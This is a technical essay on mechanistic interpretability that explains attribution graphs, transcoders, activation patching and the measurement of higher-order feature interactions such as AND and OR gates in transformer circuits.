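# Higher-order feature interactions and the limits of pairwise causal graphs of neural networks

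## Features, attribution graphs and what an edge measures

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour through its internal computation. Many of its explanations are causal graphs, in which the nodes are things the network represents while it processes an input and each edge carries one number, the effect of one node on another. Such a graph is pairwise because every edge joins a single source to a single target. Networks also contain higher-order interactions, which are effects that depend on several parts jointly. For example, one part may matter only when another is present, or the network may multiply two signals together. Whether a pairwise graph can account for these interactions depends first on what its nodes and edges stand for.

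### Activations and features

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Attention layers, which consist of several attention heads, carry information from earlier positions to later ones. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately. At the end, the model turns the last position's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input are its activations.

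Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons poorly suited to be the nodes of a graph. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore use features as nodes instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that they treat as one variable, ideally with a single recognisable meaning.

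Two tools for finding features recur in this literature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few active features. A transcoder is trained on a different job, which is to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it as

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

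where $h$ is the vector that enters the MLP, $z$ lists the feature activations, $\tilde{h}'$ is the reconstructed output, and $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each feature thus has an encoder vector (the direction it responds to) and a decoder vector (the direction it adds to the output). Training penalises both reconstruction error and the amount of feature activity, so nearly all entries of $z$ are zero on any one input; the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features each. For graphs the transcoder has a clear advantage. SAE features describe what a vector contains at one place, and an effect that runs from one SAE feature to another across an MLP still has to pass through the MLP's nonlinearity. Transcoder features replace that step.

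### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at its next token on a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced the standard method, which starts with a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one, so a single feature can represent a signal that the original model amplifies over many layers. The paper's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

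Swapping the transcoder in for the MLP layers gives a rather poor copy of the model. On test prompts where the original 18-layer model was right but less than 80% confident, the copy with the largest transcoder matched its most likely next token about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local replacement model" for each prompt. Wherever the transcoder's reconstruction differs from the MLP's true output, they add the difference as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. The attention patterns are the weights that set how much each head draws on each earlier position, and the denominators are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its scale.

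In each attention head, the QK circuit computes where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there. Freezing the attention patterns removes the QK circuit from the description, and the remaining computation is linear.

The local replacement model is built to give exactly the same outputs as the original model on the prompt being studied, so this match does not show that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it farther away.

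The graph's nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each position, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt. The virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the target's pre-activation (its value before the activation function) rises per unit of source activation. It is the sum over all linear paths from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether directly along the residual stream or through the OV circuits of attention heads. Edges from embeddings and error terms have the same form, but use those nodes' own vectors in place of activation times decoder. One backward pass from a target node computes all its incoming edges.

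Because nothing nonlinear is left between one feature and the next, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, apart from any constant bias in the encoder:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose two features with activations 2 and 3 feed a target through virtual weights of 1.5 and −0.4, and an error term contributes 0.3. The target uses a plain ReLU and has no bias. The edges are 3.0, −1.2 and 0.3, so the pre-activation and the activation are both 2.1. Without the first source, the pre-activation would be −0.9 and the activation zero. The edge of 3.0 therefore equals the fall in the pre-activation but overstates the fall in the activation by 0.9. The threshold inside each feature is the only nonlinearity that the local replacement model keeps, and it applies at the node, after the edges are summed.

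For the same reason, *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, decomposes its target feature's pre-activation rather than the activation. This decomposition is exact and remains informative when the target feature is inactive.

### Reading and checking the graph

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". In each path, features for the word feed features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics", the features for "DA" weakened, as the graph implied. The word "National" has hardly any influence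 in the graph. The researchers guess that it matters mainly by shaping attention patterns, which the method treats as given.

Raw graphs are far too large to inspect, with up to millions of edges even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues prune them by estimating each node's influence on the output. They take the absolute values of the edges, rescale them so that each node's inputs sum to one, and add up the products along all paths from the node to the output. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The influence estimates are calculated from individual edges, so whether a node is kept already depends on pairwise values.

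To test how well these numbers predict effects in the real model, the researchers ablated (removed) every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and compared the change in each downstream feature with the influence that the graph assigned to the pair. The Spearman rank correlation was a decent 0.72, but they also point out that with attention frozen, experiments are almost bound to confirm the direct edges, since these are fixed linear effects. Checking whether effects carry correctly through a chain of features is a more informative test, and the results there were weaker. One layer after a perturbation, the local replacement model and the original changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancy grew over later layers.

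An edge also measures only the direct effect, which can be a small part of the total. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which Qwen-3 14B continues with "an" to fit the coming word, "accountant". Features for the coming word drive the choice of article. But when they boosted those features and froze all the others, the effect was much weaker than when the others could respond, because much of the influence ran through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an".

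The method spread quickly. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reported that users of the Neuronpedia website had generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs by June 2025, at first for the small open model Gemma-2-2B. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same edge formula to Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes images as well as text.

### Edges from interventions

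The older way to find out what affects what in a network is to change something inside it and watch the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a method that uses two prompts differing in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites some activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the overwritten activations carried information about the landmark.

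Researchers can swap activations in either direction between a run on one prompt, called clean, and a run on another, called corrupted. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run, and those that restore the clean behaviour are sufficient for it. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run, and if this breaks the behaviour, the activations they replaced are necessary for it. The two methods can pick out different components, most obviously when a later component needs both of its inputs or can work with either one. Ablation needs no second prompt because it overwrites an activation with zero or with its average over a dataset.

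*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), a task used in several of this field's experiments. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, which is the gap between the logits of the two names. Across 100,000 such sentences, the small language model GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

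Patching a whole component changes everything downstream of it, so Wang and colleagues used path patching to measure individual edges. This method replaces a head's output only along the direct routes to a chosen target and recomputes the rest. They worked backwards from the output and arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads. One of its central links runs from the S-Inhibition Heads to the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which copy a name to the output. This link turns the Name Mover Heads' attention away from the repeated name. Path patching can register it, but an attribution graph with frozen attention patterns would leave it out.

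The price is computation, since exact patching takes a separate run for every component or edge. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a gradient. If $M$ is the output score as a function of one activation $a$, and the patch changes $a$ by $\delta$, then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Edge attribution patching extends this to edges and, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), needs only a small constant number of passes through the model, however many edges there are. The approximation fails where the score is locally flat, because a near-zero gradient gives a near-zero estimate, whatever the effect of the full swap. The common fix is to accumulate the gradient along the straight line between the clean and corrupted inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this variant, called EAP-IG (for integrated gradients).

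*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces the source of the error in attribution patching. The leading term of the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ holds the second derivatives of the score. In three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the patched neuron itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The error therefore depends mostly on how the rest of the network responds to the change.

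The word "edge" therefore covers different quantities. In an attribution graph, an edge is a contribution measured from zero, and it is exact for one prompt inside a partly frozen copy of the model. A patched edge is a change measured in the real model between two prompts, on a score the researcher chose, and its gradient version estimates that change. All three describe one source at a time. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that low error in its estimates of isolated effects does not guarantee that a circuit behaves faithfully when researchers intervene on its components together.

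### What attribution graphs omit

The largest gap that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge in their graphs is attention. The graphs record what moved from one token position to another but not why the model moved it, and the researchers say they found many cases where this makes the graphs "essentially useless". For example, given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for the next word shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that a head attended there because the word before it was also "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the option marked (B) but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. An attention score depends on a product of what is at both positions, so the researchers expect any attribution of it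 to go to pairs of features, and the number of pairs to grow quadratically.

The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity may decide the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people and things suppress them. Explaining why the model makes up a fact on a given prompt requires knowing what kept the "can't answer" features inactive, but the default graph does not include them. Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand once they suspect it matters, but finding the right one among tens of millions is harder. The group found the relevant features in this case by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

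Error terms are another gap in the graph, because they feed into other nodes but have no inputs. On a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the origin of the model's refusal could not be traced.

Finally, the transcoder may compute the right values through different steps than the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from ordinary transcoders, trained layer by layer, contained a chain in which Copenhagen features and Denmark features reinforced each other. The graph from cross-layer transcoders collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer and did not show the mutual reinforcement. If the original model does rely on that reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is simpler but less faithful.

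## What edge weights can and cannot say about joint effects

Causal graphs can contain joint effects if they keep more than the edge weights. The weights alone are not enough, because each attributed or patched edge describes one source at a time.

### Causal graphs with and without their functions

The formal object behind most causal graphs is the structural causal model, in which every variable has an equation. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, writes it as

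$$X_i = f_i(X_{PA(i)}, U_i)$$

where $PA(i)$ stands for the parents of $X_i$ (the variables with an arrow into it) and $U_i$ for influences from outside the model. Nothing restricts $f_i$. It may add its parents together, multiply them, or ignore one of them unless another is present. The arrows only record which variables the function uses.

Causal diagrams in epidemiology have the same limitation. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, mention a study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which drinking alcohol promoted infection in younger people and prevented it in older ones. The causal diagram has an arrow from alcohol to infection and another from age to infection, and it would look the same if the two effects added up. *A directed acyclic graph for interactions* explains that the standard diagram is nonparametric, so it is drawn the same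 way whether or not two causes interact. Attia, Holliday and Oldmeadow (2022), in *A proposal for capturing interaction and effect modification using DAGs*, regard this as a gap in the framework. The last two articles propose extended diagrams to fill it.

*Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (Rommens, Traversa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a graph can exactly reproduce any finite system whose nodes update according to the states of other nodes, whatever interactions the system contains. The proof, which is almost trivial, is to draw an arrow to each node from every variable its update uses and then give the node its full update function. *Graphs as focal interaction systems in higher-order dynamics* (2026) distinguishes reproducing a system's behaviour from displaying its interactions. A graph with unrestricted functions can reproduce behaviour as well as any other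 representation, but its arrows don't show how a node's inputs group together.

The situation changes once a single number per edge replaces the functions. All that anyone can rebuild from those numbers and a constant is a sum. Consider two units with the same inputs:

$$g(a,b) = a + b - 1, \qquad h(a,b) = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

On a prompt where $a = b = 1$, both units, $g$ and $h$, output 1. Each input has activation 1 and weight 1, so all the edges equal 1. Every derivative at this point is also 1. Removing just one input takes each unit's output from 1 to 0. The units differ only when both inputs are removed, in which case $g$ outputs −1 and $h$ outputs 0. For inputs that are 0 or 1, $h$ is the logical AND of the two, while $g$ has no joint effect. Edge weights, gradients and single ablations from this prompt can't distinguish the two units.

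### The interaction between two features

The fourth measurement, with both inputs removed, is what makes it possible to define an interaction. Let $f(1,1)$ be the output with both features in place, $f(1,0)$ the output with only the first, and so on, where 0 means that the researcher has set a feature to its baseline value. The interaction is

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

Regrouping the terms gives $[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] - [f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$, which is the effect of the first feature when the second is present minus its effect when the second is absent. This difference is $1 - 0 - 0 - 1 = 0$ for $g$ and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for $h$. It is zero exactly when the output over these four states is a constant plus a separate contribution from each feature.

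Exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, has an interaction of −2. Rommens and colleagues use it to show that rewriting a function in terms of a single number doesn't remove the interaction. XOR can be written as a function of $x_1 + 2x_2$ that returns 1 when this sum is 1 or 2 and returns 0 when it is 0 or 3, but the interaction is then in the outer function. A feature in an attribution graph is also a function of a sum rather than a sum of functions, so its inputs can interact in the same way.

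The weight of a single edge also includes interactions when researchers measure it by patching. Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat one component as the first input and everything that bypasses it as the second. Noising measures the component's effect while the bypass is clean, and denoising measures it while the bypass is corrupted, so by the regrouped formula the two results differ by exactly $I$. A noising score therefore includes the component's interaction with the bypass, and researchers cannot tell from the score alone how much of it is interaction.

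This can greatly affect which components are judged important. The group ranked attention heads by both methods. On a subject-verb agreement task where the two prompts differ by one word, the rankings for GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996. On IOI in the larger GPT-2 medium, with a corrupted prompt that replaces the names with three different ones, the correlation was only 0.15.

The reason is mostly curvature. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ the change in its bypass, then

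$$I = \delta_M^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the Hessian of the score, averaged over the region between the four measurements. Small changes therefore give small interactions, and if everything downstream is affine (linear plus a constant), the interaction is zero however large the changes are. This gives some reason to distrust benchmarks built on Tracr, a tool that compiles hand-written programs into transformers and stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested, the interaction was negligible for every component and prompt pair. A method that ignores interactions could do very well there and still fail on a trained model.

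### More than two features

For a larger group of features, let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ remain in place. Such a set is a coalition. The Möbius coefficients $m(T)$ split the output among all the subsets of $S$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T), \qquad m(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R)$$

The coefficient of the empty set is the output with every feature removed. A single feature's coefficient is the effect of restoring it alone, and a pair's coefficient is the interaction $I$ with all other features absent. The coefficient of a set of three is the output with only those three present, minus the coefficients of all its smaller subsets, including the empty set. The function's interaction order is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient. Computing every coefficient for $n$ features takes $2^n$ measurements, or about a million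 for 20 features. Shapley-type indices condense the coefficients into fewer numbers by dividing each one among the features or groups involved.

Rommens and colleagues prove that, for binary variables, the coefficients depend only on the function, not on its representation. A system therefore has the same interaction order whether it is drawn as a graph or as a hypergraph, whose edges can join more than two nodes. Order is also separate from complexity. Parity (whether an odd number of inputs are on) has a one-line definition for any number of inputs, but its order equals the number of inputs. A weighted sum with random weights has order one, even though specifying it takes a long list of numbers.

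Even a graph together with the interaction order leaves a lot open. Rommens and colleagues compare the product of three binary inputs, which is 1 only if all three are on, with their majority, which is 1 if at least two are:

$$\text{product} = x_1x_2x_3, \qquad \text{majority} = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3$$

Both functions have arrows from the same three inputs and have order three, but the product has one nonzero coefficient and the majority has four. When all three inputs are on, the majority's three pairwise terms add up to 3 but the output has to be 1, so the third-order term subtracts 2. That term corrects the pairwise sum and doesn't come from a separate three-way mechanism. A high-order coefficient therefore doesn't always mean that part of the network detects that exact combination of inputs.

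The coefficients also depend on the reference state. Coding an input's absence as 1 and its presence as 0 gives the product and the majority nonzero interactions on the same sets, although the values still differ. The interaction order and the largest interacting sets stay the same under this change, but the smaller interacting sets may differ. With continuous variables, the change can be more drastic. For $\sin(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$, the second-order mixed derivatives vanish at the origin and the third-order one doesn't, while the reverse is true at a point where the inputs sum to $\pi/2$. A researcher who reports an interaction between network features therefore needs to state the baseline, such as zero, a dataset average or a corrupted prompt.

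### What joint ablation reveals

Experimenters usually start from the intact network and remove things. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the falls in output from removing each feature alone, and $\Delta_{12}$ the fall from removing both. Then

$$\Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2 = [f(1,1) - f(0,0)] - [f(1,1) - f(0,1)] - [f(1,1) - f(1,0)] = -I$$

The excess of the joint ablation over the sum of the single ones is minus the interaction, which gives the following pattern for two binary inputs:

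| Relation | Output with both, one, neither | Sum of single ablations | Joint ablation | Excess | Interaction | Ablation is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | additive |
| AND | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | +1 | subadditive |
| OR | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 | superadditive |

Under AND, removing one input has the full effect, and removing the second adds nothing. Under OR, the effect appears only when both inputs are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a case of the OR kind in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Removing eleven heads together, some of which act as backups for the others, changed the score by 1.30, while the effects of removing each head separately added up to 0.67.

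Papers differ on which of these two quantities they call the interaction. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), which measures an attention head and an MLP layer in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, uses the term for the excess, so the interaction for an AND is negative. For Vaidvanathan and colleagues, an AND has a positive interaction between a component and its bypass, but a negative "cross-interaction" between two ablated components.

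With more than two features the rule becomes less informative. Removing one feature deletes every coefficient that involves it, so the single ablations together count a coefficient of order $k$ a total of $k$ times, whereas the joint ablation counts it once. The excess is therefore

$$-\sum_{|T| \geq 2} (|T| - 1)\, m(T)$$

The joint ablation effect minus the sum of the individual effects is −2 for the product of three inputs. For the majority it is +1, even though all of the majority's pairwise coefficients are positive, because the third-order term outweighs them. Whether a group's ablation is subadditive or superadditive depends on a weighted total of its interaction coefficients, so it doesn't determine how any particular pair within the group behaves.

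The effects of large groups can also be non-additive. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference on IOI by 3.68, which is less than the drop from ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been ablated, they shift the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. A single signed weight for these 118 heads would have the wrong sign in one of the two cases.

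The sign of an interaction is easy to misread. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the results of ablating three features at a time in a model of individual cells. Of 5,000 measured effects on other features, 94.1% were subadditive and only 7 were superadditive, which the paper interprets as redundancy. That word is fair if it means the features' effects overlap. But the data are evidence against redundancy in the sense that one feature can stand in for another, because backups would have made the ablations superadditive.

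### Components in series

Subadditive ablation doesn't establish an AND either. Suppose feature $A$ has activation 2, feature $B$ computes $2A = 4$, and the output is $B$. Removing $A$ takes $B$ to zero and lowers the output by 4. Removing $B$ also lowers it by 4, and so does removing both. The single effects add up to 8 and the joint effect is 4, so the excess is −4 and the interaction is +4. An AND would give the same pattern, but in this network every step is linear and no node has more than one input.

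The two ablations cut the same path in two places. In a linear network, the excess is the negative of the part of $A$'s effect that passes through $B$. If $B$ lowers the output, the sign flips and a plain chain looks like an OR. The interaction disappears if the researcher holds $B$ at its original value while removing $A$, because $A$ then has no effect of its own. Testing whether a node combines its inputs requires varying its direct inputs independently, rather than removing upstream components and letting the rest of the network respond.

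Curvature doesn't solve this problem. The result that interactions vanish in an affine network applies to a component and its bypass, which both feed into the same point in the residual stream, but not to two components when one feeds the other.

Real circuits contain many such chains. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition heads receive information from nine earlier heads that help detect the repeated name. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and one of these earlier heads, and every pair was subadditive, with an excess between −0.004 and −0.503. They describe this as serial dependency and note that Heimersheim and Nanda class such dependencies as AND structures. The S-Inhibition heads also affect two heads that promote the wrong name. All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head and one of these two heads were superadditive, as expected from a chain that ends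 in a harmful component. Both results are consistent with paths in series. The circuit may well contain conjunctions too, but we can't tell that from the signs of these excesses. The same doubt applies to the head-and-MLP measurements in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, since each head and MLP came from different layers.

### Recovering a conjunction from an attribution graph

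The ReLU example at the start of this section was a little unfair to attribution graphs, because nobody has to read their edges without the nodes. A target's activation depends on the sum of its incoming edges, so if $c$ is its bias and $\sigma$ its activation function, its activation with only the sources in $S$ left in place is

$$v(S) = \sigma\Big(c + \sum_{s \in S} A_{s \to t}\Big)$$

For $h$, with two edges of 1 and a bias of −1, this calculation gives the correct value for all four coalitions, and therefore the correct interaction. It also works for the earlier example, where two features have edges of 3.0 and −1.2 and an error term has an edge of 0.3. With the error term left in place, the target's activation is 2.1 with both features, 3.3 with only the first, 0 with only the second and 0.3 with neither, so the interaction is −0.9. The calculation is exact for direct effects inside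 the local replacement model, where one threshold and one bias per node are enough to recover interactions of any order among that node's inputs.

A single such node cannot compute some functions, and the graph then needs more nodes. Ameisen and colleagues point out a "parallelogram constraint" on thresholded sums. If a feature is active for the input pairs $x + y$ and $z + w$, it must also be active for at least one of $x + w$ and $z + y$. A feature for "the sum is 5" that responded to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. XOR is impossible for the same reason. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph contains intermediate features for particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and these feed features for sums ending in 5. Because each of these combinations has its own node, an ordinary edge can carry its effect to later features.

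The reply works for a conjunction at one thresholded node, but the influence scores used for pruning are computed without a threshold. Losing the products inside attention and normalisation is more serious, because no node threshold can restore a factor that the method has frozen. The default graph also has no node for a conjunction that failed to fire because one of its inputs was missing.

A threshold may also depend on other features. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studies graphs between SAEs at neighbouring layers, mainly TopK SAEs. A TopK SAE scores every feature, keeps the $k$ highest positive scores and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can switch on or off because another feature's score changed. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia language models, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected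 in 74% to 89% of cases. The standard graph holds the original selection fixed, so it misses these changes.

Li's remedy is close to the reply above. It adds the predicted change to every feature's score, then reapplies the selection rule. On one of these pairs, this cut the median relative error of the predicted feature changes from 0.739 to 0.121. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, where each feature has its own fixed threshold, the error fell from 0.075 to 0.022. The method needs the scores of unselected features, which an ordinary attribution graph doesn't keep, and the new cutoff. When Li kept all the features but used the old cutoff, the error on the same TopK pair, pooled over interventions of three strengths, was 0.516 instead of 0.033.

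The improvement is weakest for joint effects. Li's edges are derivatives of a whole layer, and their linear predictions get worse as the total change grows. On SAEs that Li trained, the corrected graph's error rose from 0.287 when two features were ablated together to 0.458 with sixteen, which was still better than the standard graph's 0.551. On the public pair, the corrected graph did worse than the standard one when sixteen features were ablated, with errors of 0.670 and 0.631 respectively.

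Better predictions of features didn't lead to better predictions of behaviour, either. Li wrote each graph's predicted feature values back into the model and compared the resulting change in subject-verb agreement with the true change. The corrected graph had an average error of 0.285 logits, against 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When features enter or leave the selection, the SAE's reconstruction jumps by more than the model's activation does. The part the SAE fails to reconstruct normally cancels the difference, but the test held that part fixed.

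## AND, OR and additive gates in circuits

The threshold unit $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ computes an AND because its bias cancels the contribution of one input. With $n$ inputs, a bias of $-(n-1)$ gives the AND of all of them. Real layers, however, may not have a separate unit for each conjunction.

### Many conjunctions from few neurons

A thousand features have almost half a million pairs, so a layer with one neuron for the AND of each pair would be enormous. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that far fewer neurons are enough if only a few features are active at once. They connect each neuron to a small random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron fires whenever at least two features in its subset are active. To compute the AND of features 1 and 2, they average the outputs of all the neurons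 connected to both.

Suppose that 100 neurons read from both features 1 and 2, and that 3 of these also read from feature 7. If only features 1 and 2 are active, all 100 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If only features 1 and 7 are active, just those 3 neurons fire, so the average is 0.03 instead of the correct 0. The error stays small because few neurons read from any particular set of three features.

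With $m$ features and $d$ neurons, Hänni and colleagues connect each feature to each neuron with probability $p = \log^2 m / \sqrt{d}$. Any two features then share about $p^2 d = \log^4 m$ neurons, and a given third feature connects to only a fraction $p$ of these. If the layer receives every feature on a separate input, the required width grows as $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$ for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error $\varepsilon$. If the inputs are in superposition, the width grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$. Imitating a deep circuit of width $m$ requires a width that grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$, along with extra layers to clean up accumulated errors.

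These rates describe very large $m$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that $\log_2^8 m$ is about 25 billion for a million features. That is less than the 500 billion pairs, but the reduction makes little practical difference.

Hänni and colleagues also show that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND. The readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) can therefore find an AND that later layers do not use, so showing that they use it requires an intervention.

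Shi and colleagues describe a later lower bound by Adler and Shavit on the width of a network with fixed depth and numerical precision that can be set up to compute any chosen list of $n$ ANDs. The width must be at least of order $\sqrt{n \log n}$, whereas storing the $n$ results takes only about $\log n$ dimensions. The all-pairs network can be narrower than this bound because its list of ANDs never changes.

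Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, ask how many dimensions the stored vector needs if each AND has its own threshold unit and all of them read from the same $m$ superposed features, $k$ of which are active. When $k$ is very small compared with $m$, the vector needs between $2k \log m$ and $16k \log m$ dimensions. Moving the threshold from the midpoint between one and two active inputs to its best position cuts the number of dimensions needed by a factor of four. Making the expected number of errors vanish takes twice as many dimensions as making every output correct with high probability, because the ANDs share features. One badly misread feature spoils many ANDs at once, so a rare bad draw can dominate the average error count.

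These proofs don't show that training finds such circuits. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on the all-pairs task, typically using 1,000 neurons to compute 4,950 ANDs of 100 inputs, with 3 inputs active. The networks solved it with a dense circuit, not the sparse one from the proof. Each neuron gave every input one of just two weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

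For any two inputs, the neurons then fall into four classes according to the signs of their two weights, and the readout is

$$4\,(y_{++} + y_{--} - y_{+-} - y_{-+})$$

where $y_{+-}$, for example, is the output of a neuron with a positive weight for the first input and a negative weight for the second. Take a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs. With both inputs on, $y_{++}$ is 0.25 and the other three are zero, so the readout is 1. With one input on, two classes output 0.15 with opposite signs in the formula and cancel. Training found this circuit even when the layer had enough neurons to give each AND its own. With 10 or more active inputs it tended to fail, particularly in narrow layers, and some networks fell back on outputs close to $0.4(v_i + v_j)$, which is a sum and not an AND.

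The training objective also affects how a network uses its neurons. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over networks with 50 neurons trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Bhagat and colleagues traced an apparent success at this task to an unintended linear term in the target. Without that term, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a network trained on squared error computed the ReLU for half the features and ignored the rest. When they used a fourth-power error instead, they found that the network shared neurons between features, using 5 to 7 for each.

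In all the shared solutions, a conjunction is a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many conjunctions. A graph with neurons as nodes would therefore spread one AND over many edges. A graph with features as nodes does better only if the transcoder learns a feature for that particular conjunction.

### Sorting edges by noising and denoising

Circuit discovery usually works at a coarser level, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, and aims to find a small set of edges that reproduces a behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting those edges by how the receiving node combines its inputs. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ send signals to $B$, the three form an AND gate when $B = A_1 \wedge A_2$, an OR gate when $B = A_1 \vee A_2$, and an additive gate (ADDER) when $B = A_1 + A_2$. A gate may have more than two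 senders.

Their toy transformer has two heads that each output 1, and the receiver applies a function to the sum $x$ of their outputs. The function $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ makes an AND gate, and $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ makes an OR gate. For the additive gate, the receiver applies a plain ReLU and the second head outputs 1.5 instead of 1.

Noising one edge at a time works like the single ablations discussed earlier, so it finds both edges of the AND and neither edge of the OR. Denoising does the reverse. It starts with both inputs corrupted, so restoring either input of the OR switches $B$ on, while restoring one input of the AND has no effect. Either method finds both edges of the additive gate. Chen and colleagues therefore discover one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compare them. They classify edges found only by noising as AND edges, edges found only by denoising as OR edges,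 and edges found by both as additive.

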